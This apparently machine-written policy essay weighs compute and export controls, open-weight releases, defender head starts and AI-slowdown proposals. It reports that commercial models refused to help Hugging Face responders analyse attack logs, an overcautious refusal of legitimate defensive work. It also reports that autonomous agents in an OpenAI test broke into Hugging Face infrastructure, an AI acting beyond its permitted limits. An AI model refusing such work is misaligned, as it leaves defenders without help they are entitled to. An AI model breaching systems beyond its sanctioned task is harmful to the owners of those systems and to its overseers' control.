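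The same cost difference means that controls on training do nothing about a model once its developer has published the weights. As Commey points out, American chip controls may slow the training of future models but can't stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing one it has already trained. The cost of running the largest models is still some obstacle. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. At $2 per chip-hour, that comes to about $3,000 a day, which would deter a hobbyist but not a well-organised criminal group.

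### Harms that need very little compute

Some harmful uses don't need a large model. In *Small models, big threats*, RAND researcher Puri (2026) studied models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, which can run on consumer hardware. Puri collected the scores of more than 5,000 open models on six benchmarks and averaged them for each model. The model size needed to reach an average of 35 per cent fell about tenfold in a year.

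Puri then simulated disinformation, targeted phishing, voice-cloning fraud and deepfake campaigns, basing their scale on real cases. He divided each campaign into pieces of text, images and audio, measured the computation each piece took on an Nvidia V100, and varied assumptions such as model size and image resolution. Most of the campaigns fitted largely within the capacity of one V100 or one Apple M2 Ultra, neither of which was under export control. Ten V100s, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, had more capacity than even the upper estimate for any campaign required.

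A rough calculation shows why the requirement is so low. In one of Puri's cases, a network of automated accounts posted 50,000 to 100,000 messages about Brexit. At 50 tokens each, 100,000 messages come to 5 million tokens. A model with 30 billion parameters needs about 6 × 10^10 FLOP per token, so generating them all would take about 3 × 10^17 FLOP. One H100 running at a tenth of its peak speed could do that in less than an hour.

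A much lower compute threshold wouldn't solve this problem. Puri also measured five legitimate uses, including predicting protein structures, transcribing customer calls and recognising objects for self-driving cars. Each took more compute than any of the harmful campaigns, so a threshold low enough to stop the campaigns would also stop ordinary research and business uses like these.

The study shows that attackers can afford to generate this material, but not that it would work. Puri assumes models of this size are good enough and acknowledges that nobody has fully proved it. A score of 35 per cent was also modest on a leaderboard whose best model scored 52. The results therefore provide little evidence about skills that still require a frontier model, such as finding new flaws in well-defended software. A delay is still possible for those skills. Puri also accepts that limits on compute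 can reduce harms that grow with scale, such as mass surveillance.

### Who waits when a model is withheld

A restriction can delay defenders as well as attackers, and Commey's model compares the two delays. It divides the people affected into sophisticated adversaries, opportunistic attackers and defenders spread across many organisations. When a developer withholds an AI model, adversaries and defenders look for a substitute, which they might steal, distil, buy through a middleman or download from a foreign developer. The chance of finding one is constant over time, at a rate of λ per year, so the average wait is 1/λ years.

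Releasing the model helps only those who would not otherwise have found a substitute. After t years, the expected capability that release has added for a group is

q × e^(−λt)

where q is how useful the model is to that group. Commey's baseline gives adversaries a rate of 0.95 and defenders a rate of 0.70, or average waits of about 13 and 17 months. After one year, 39 per cent of adversaries and 50 per cent of defenders would still have no substitute. If the model were equally useful to both, release would add more to the defenders' capability. But opportunistic attackers have few other ways to get a substitute, so they would gain nearly the model's full value.

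Commey uses a fuller version to compare four policies, counting the benefits of access, the harm from misuse and the drawback of being unable to recall published weights. The last column shows how often each policy came out best when he varied 13 inputs across 2,048 combinations.

| Policy | Welfare at baseline (higher is better) | Share of combinations where it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Developer keeps control of access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
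| Selected defenders first, then public release | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Immediate release with removable safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Immediate release with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

Commey chose the inputs to illustrate competing mechanisms and did not estimate them from data, so the shares are not probabilities. They also depend heavily on the ranges he allowed. Permanent control was best in 7.7 per cent of combinations with narrow ranges and 32.3 per cent with wide ones. The directions of the effects are more informative. In the main set, control was best in 2.5 per cent of cases when opportunistic misuse was in its lowest quarter and 38.2 per cent when it was in its highest. Control did worse when sophisticated adversaries could find substitutes quickly.

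The model also illustrates what limiting compute could add. An adversary's total rate is the sum of the rates for each way of getting a substitute. Suppose training its own model accounts for a quarter of the total rate of 0.95. A perfect limit on training compute would then lengthen its average wait from 13 months to 17. Now suppose the foreign models it could download also depend on restricted chips, and the two routes together make up half the total rate, with theft and distillation making up the rest. A limit that blocked both routes would double the wait to 25 months. These proportions are invented, but they show why a limit on the developers who publish models could matter more than a limit on the attackers themselves.

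Delaying open models also keeps them from defenders, who needed one in an incident in July 2026. An autonomous agent broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Commey recounts that the company's response team asked commercial models to analyse the attack, but the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team instead used GLM-5.2, an open model, on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. One incident can't show how often this happens, and commercial providers could address the problem by giving vetted responders a less restricted model. Hugging Face recommended keeping safeguards on hosted models and having a private model in reserve.

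### What defenders can do with the time

Pilz and colleagues argue that the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread is valuable because governments and companies can use it to prepare. Leading developers could tell governments what their models can do and use those models to find security flaws. Governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA and control laboratory equipment, which would make a biological weapon harder to build even if the instructions were widely available. Some defences have drawbacks; for example, a system that detects AI-driven manipulation might have to read private messages.

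Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, call this kind of preparation "adaptation", meaning any measure that reduces the harm from a capability once it has spread to a given extent. They divide these measures into those that avoid a harmful use, those that defend against it and those that remedy its effects. For a cyberattack, the three could be prosecuting attackers, repairing software and keeping good backups.

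Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University's CSET, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she argues that governments should use this buffer to prepare, because stopping the spread indefinitely would require increasingly intrusive controls as the capability's cost fell. Limits on compute could lengthen the buffer. But defenders lose part of the buffer if the first developer keeps the capability secret, so telling the right people about it can help as much as extra delay.

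In Commey's model, if defences and substitutes both arrive at constant rates and the developer sets no date for public release, the chance that a given defence is ready first is

chance = adversary's average wait ÷ (adversary's average wait + defender's average time to deploy)

An extra month therefore helps most when the two times are similar. If defenders need ten years, an extra month makes almost no difference.

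### Mythos Preview and the pace of repair

The best recent example comes from cybersecurity. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because of its hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations early access so they could find and fix flaws in their software.

AISI and Epoch AI estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber skills by only about four to seven months, so the head start was short. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which also made a large jump in cyber ability in April, may have reduced the advantage further, though OpenAI could monitor its customers and cut them off.

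Repairs took much longer. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) reports on the security firm VulnCheck's review of Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. About seven months after the programme began, about 4 per cent were marked as fixed. At that pace, about 31 a month, the remaining repairs would take 13 years.

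The real pace is probably better than this. Many reports must have arrived well after April, maintainers may have fixed flaws that the ledger still listed as open, and some flaws matter far more than others. But a repair protects nobody until users install it. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The attacks are possible because Firefox's developers publish the corrected code before the update reaches users, and the correction shows an attacker where the flaw was.

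The formula gives a rough idea of how much an extra delay would have helped. Doubling the compute gap between leaders and followers adds about three months to the lag, if compute alone determines it. The table compares attackers who wait an average of six months with attackers who wait nine.

| Average time to repair a flaw | Chance the repair comes first, six-month wait | Chance the repair comes first, nine-month wait |
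|---|---|---|
| 13 years | 4% | 5% |
| 1 year | 33% | 43% |
| 5 months | 55% | 64% |

At the slowest pace, the extra three months hardly matter, but cutting the average repair time to a year would raise the chance from 4 to 33 per cent. Faster repair also makes the extra months more useful. Money for maintainers, better automatic testing and faster updates would therefore do more at present than a slightly longer lag. The White House made a start in July 2026 by announcing Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that checks flaws found with AI and passes them to the organisations that need to act. Commey notes that the announcement gave no figures for how quickly anyone repaired the flaws.

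Glasswing shows that a developer can create a buffer of several months without defenders being able to use much of it. It doesn't show that early access is useless, because defenders would otherwise have started the repairs later, and the 217 flaws they repaired may include some in software that millions of people use.

### Slowing down without being overtaken

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would use a delay differently. In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, he accepted the argument that China would overtake the United States if only American developers slowed down. He proposed using export controls to create a lead. With a two-year lead, for example, American companies might be able to spend six months making their models safe. He added that the plan might prove futile.

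The argument became more urgent in 2026 as AI began to do more of the work of building new models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress in capabilities because of this change and the Hugging Face attack, which agents in an OpenAI test carried out. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on safety research. He argues that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models were too weak to reveal the problems that matter now.

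Amodei's plan has three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each leading company, companies in democratic countries would agree on standards and limits, and governments would then seek an agreement with China. He still calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), and he wants the United States to keep its export controls while it negotiates. Rhodium Group describes this reasoning as a case for the strictest possible controls, since on this view the United States can safely slow down only if China does too.

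The actual lead is much shorter than the one in Amodei's example. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and a quarter of that is less than two months. Rhodium's strict scenario would double the American advantage in total compute in 2027, from sixfold to 12-fold. If the leader then stopped improving, and the follower had to catch up without copying while its effective compute grew 12.6-fold a year, a sixfold advantage would last eight and a half months and a 12-fold advantage about 12. If the follower could add no chips and its methods improved threefold a year, the 12-fold advantage would last 27 months. Gaining enough time for Amodei's purpose would therefore require a lasting limit on the follower's growth, which is much harder to enforce than a one-time cut. These estimates assume that the leader stops improving, and it would stay ahead for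 longer if it only slowed down.

Critics reply that the controls make the race worse. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that China's commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay further proof that the United States was seeking "technological hegemony". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. A government that expects its rival to use a lead against it has reason to spend more on catching up and is less likely to accept limits of its own.

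Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, agrees that China won't sign an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place, but concludes that the United States should threaten to throttle China's AI development to get a mutual agreement. Controls are useful for this only if Washington is willing to relax them in exchange, because China has little reason to agree if the United States intends to keep its lead whatever China does. Neither side of this debate can point to a negotiation that has tested these claims.

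Export controls can also give the leaders more time, but without a binding rule, nothing forces them to slow down. A company could use the time for safety research, or to build the next model sooner and win more customers. Anthropic has taken some voluntary steps. It has begun working with outside evaluators, and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei disclosed a delay in training. But he also wants legislation that would require audits and limit the speed of development.

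### The costs of restricting compute

**Concentrated power.** In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the AI industry regulate itself and points out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow. It was also preparing to go public. Leading companies benefit commercially when their rivals have fewer chips, whether or not anyone is safer. Commey makes a similar point about withheld models. A developer keeps the income from selling access but doesn't suffer the harm to defenders who go without, so it may restrict a model more than is good for society. The opposite can happen when a company publishes a model to win users, because it doesn't suffer the harm that others do with the model.

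How much power a restriction concentrates depends on its design. Export controls protect American companies from foreign rivals but leave American start-ups free to buy chips. A cap on the largest training runs would affect the leading companies first. A licensing system could favour companies that can afford the legal costs.

Limits on compute could reduce outside scrutiny if they lead to fewer or weaker open models. Independent researchers can examine and modify a model they have downloaded, but with a hosted model they can do only what the company allows. They would therefore depend more on the companies they are trying to check. Pilz and colleagues recommend giving responsible researchers controlled access to model weights, which could preserve much of the benefit of open models if someone other than the developer helps decide who qualifies.

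**Lost benefits for poorer countries.** The November 2026 rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Brazil and three other countries, whoever the customers are. A university or hospital there may face delays because other buyers diverted chips to China. Slower development of Chinese open models would also deprive these countries of cheap models that they can adapt and run themselves. China's government prominently advocates this kind of access. According to Commey, its 2025 plan for global AI governance calls for international open-source communities and for helping developing countries build their own capacity. China has an obvious interest in other countries adopting its models, but those countries would still lose something if the models arrived later. Paid access to American models is only a partial substitute, since a US government order in June 2026 led Anthropic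 to cut off users without warning, even in allied countries.

**Retaliation.** Rhodium thinks Washington fears Chinese retaliation. The damage is hard to estimate in advance because China can choose where to respond, including in industries unrelated to AI. Even the threat of retaliation can do harm if it makes enforcement unpredictable, because companies then bear much of the expense of the controls while Chinese developers still get many of the chips.

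These drawbacks are a reason to put more effort into defences that don't depend on keeping chips from anyone. For example, reliable backups help protect a hospital whether its attacker downloaded a model, stole one or trained one on smuggled chips. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call the resilience of society the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but think changes in people and organisations will largely determine how fast AI affects the world.

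Resilience can't always replace delay, because some defences are slow to deploy. Software companies can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, but a new vaccine takes months to test and manufacture. Pilz and colleagues therefore advise governments to prepare early to restrict capabilities that strongly favour attackers. Limiting compute is a poor way to restrict specialised biological models, which can be dangerous after far less training than a frontier language model needs. Screening DNA orders and controlling laboratory equipment may protect people from them better than any limit on chips.
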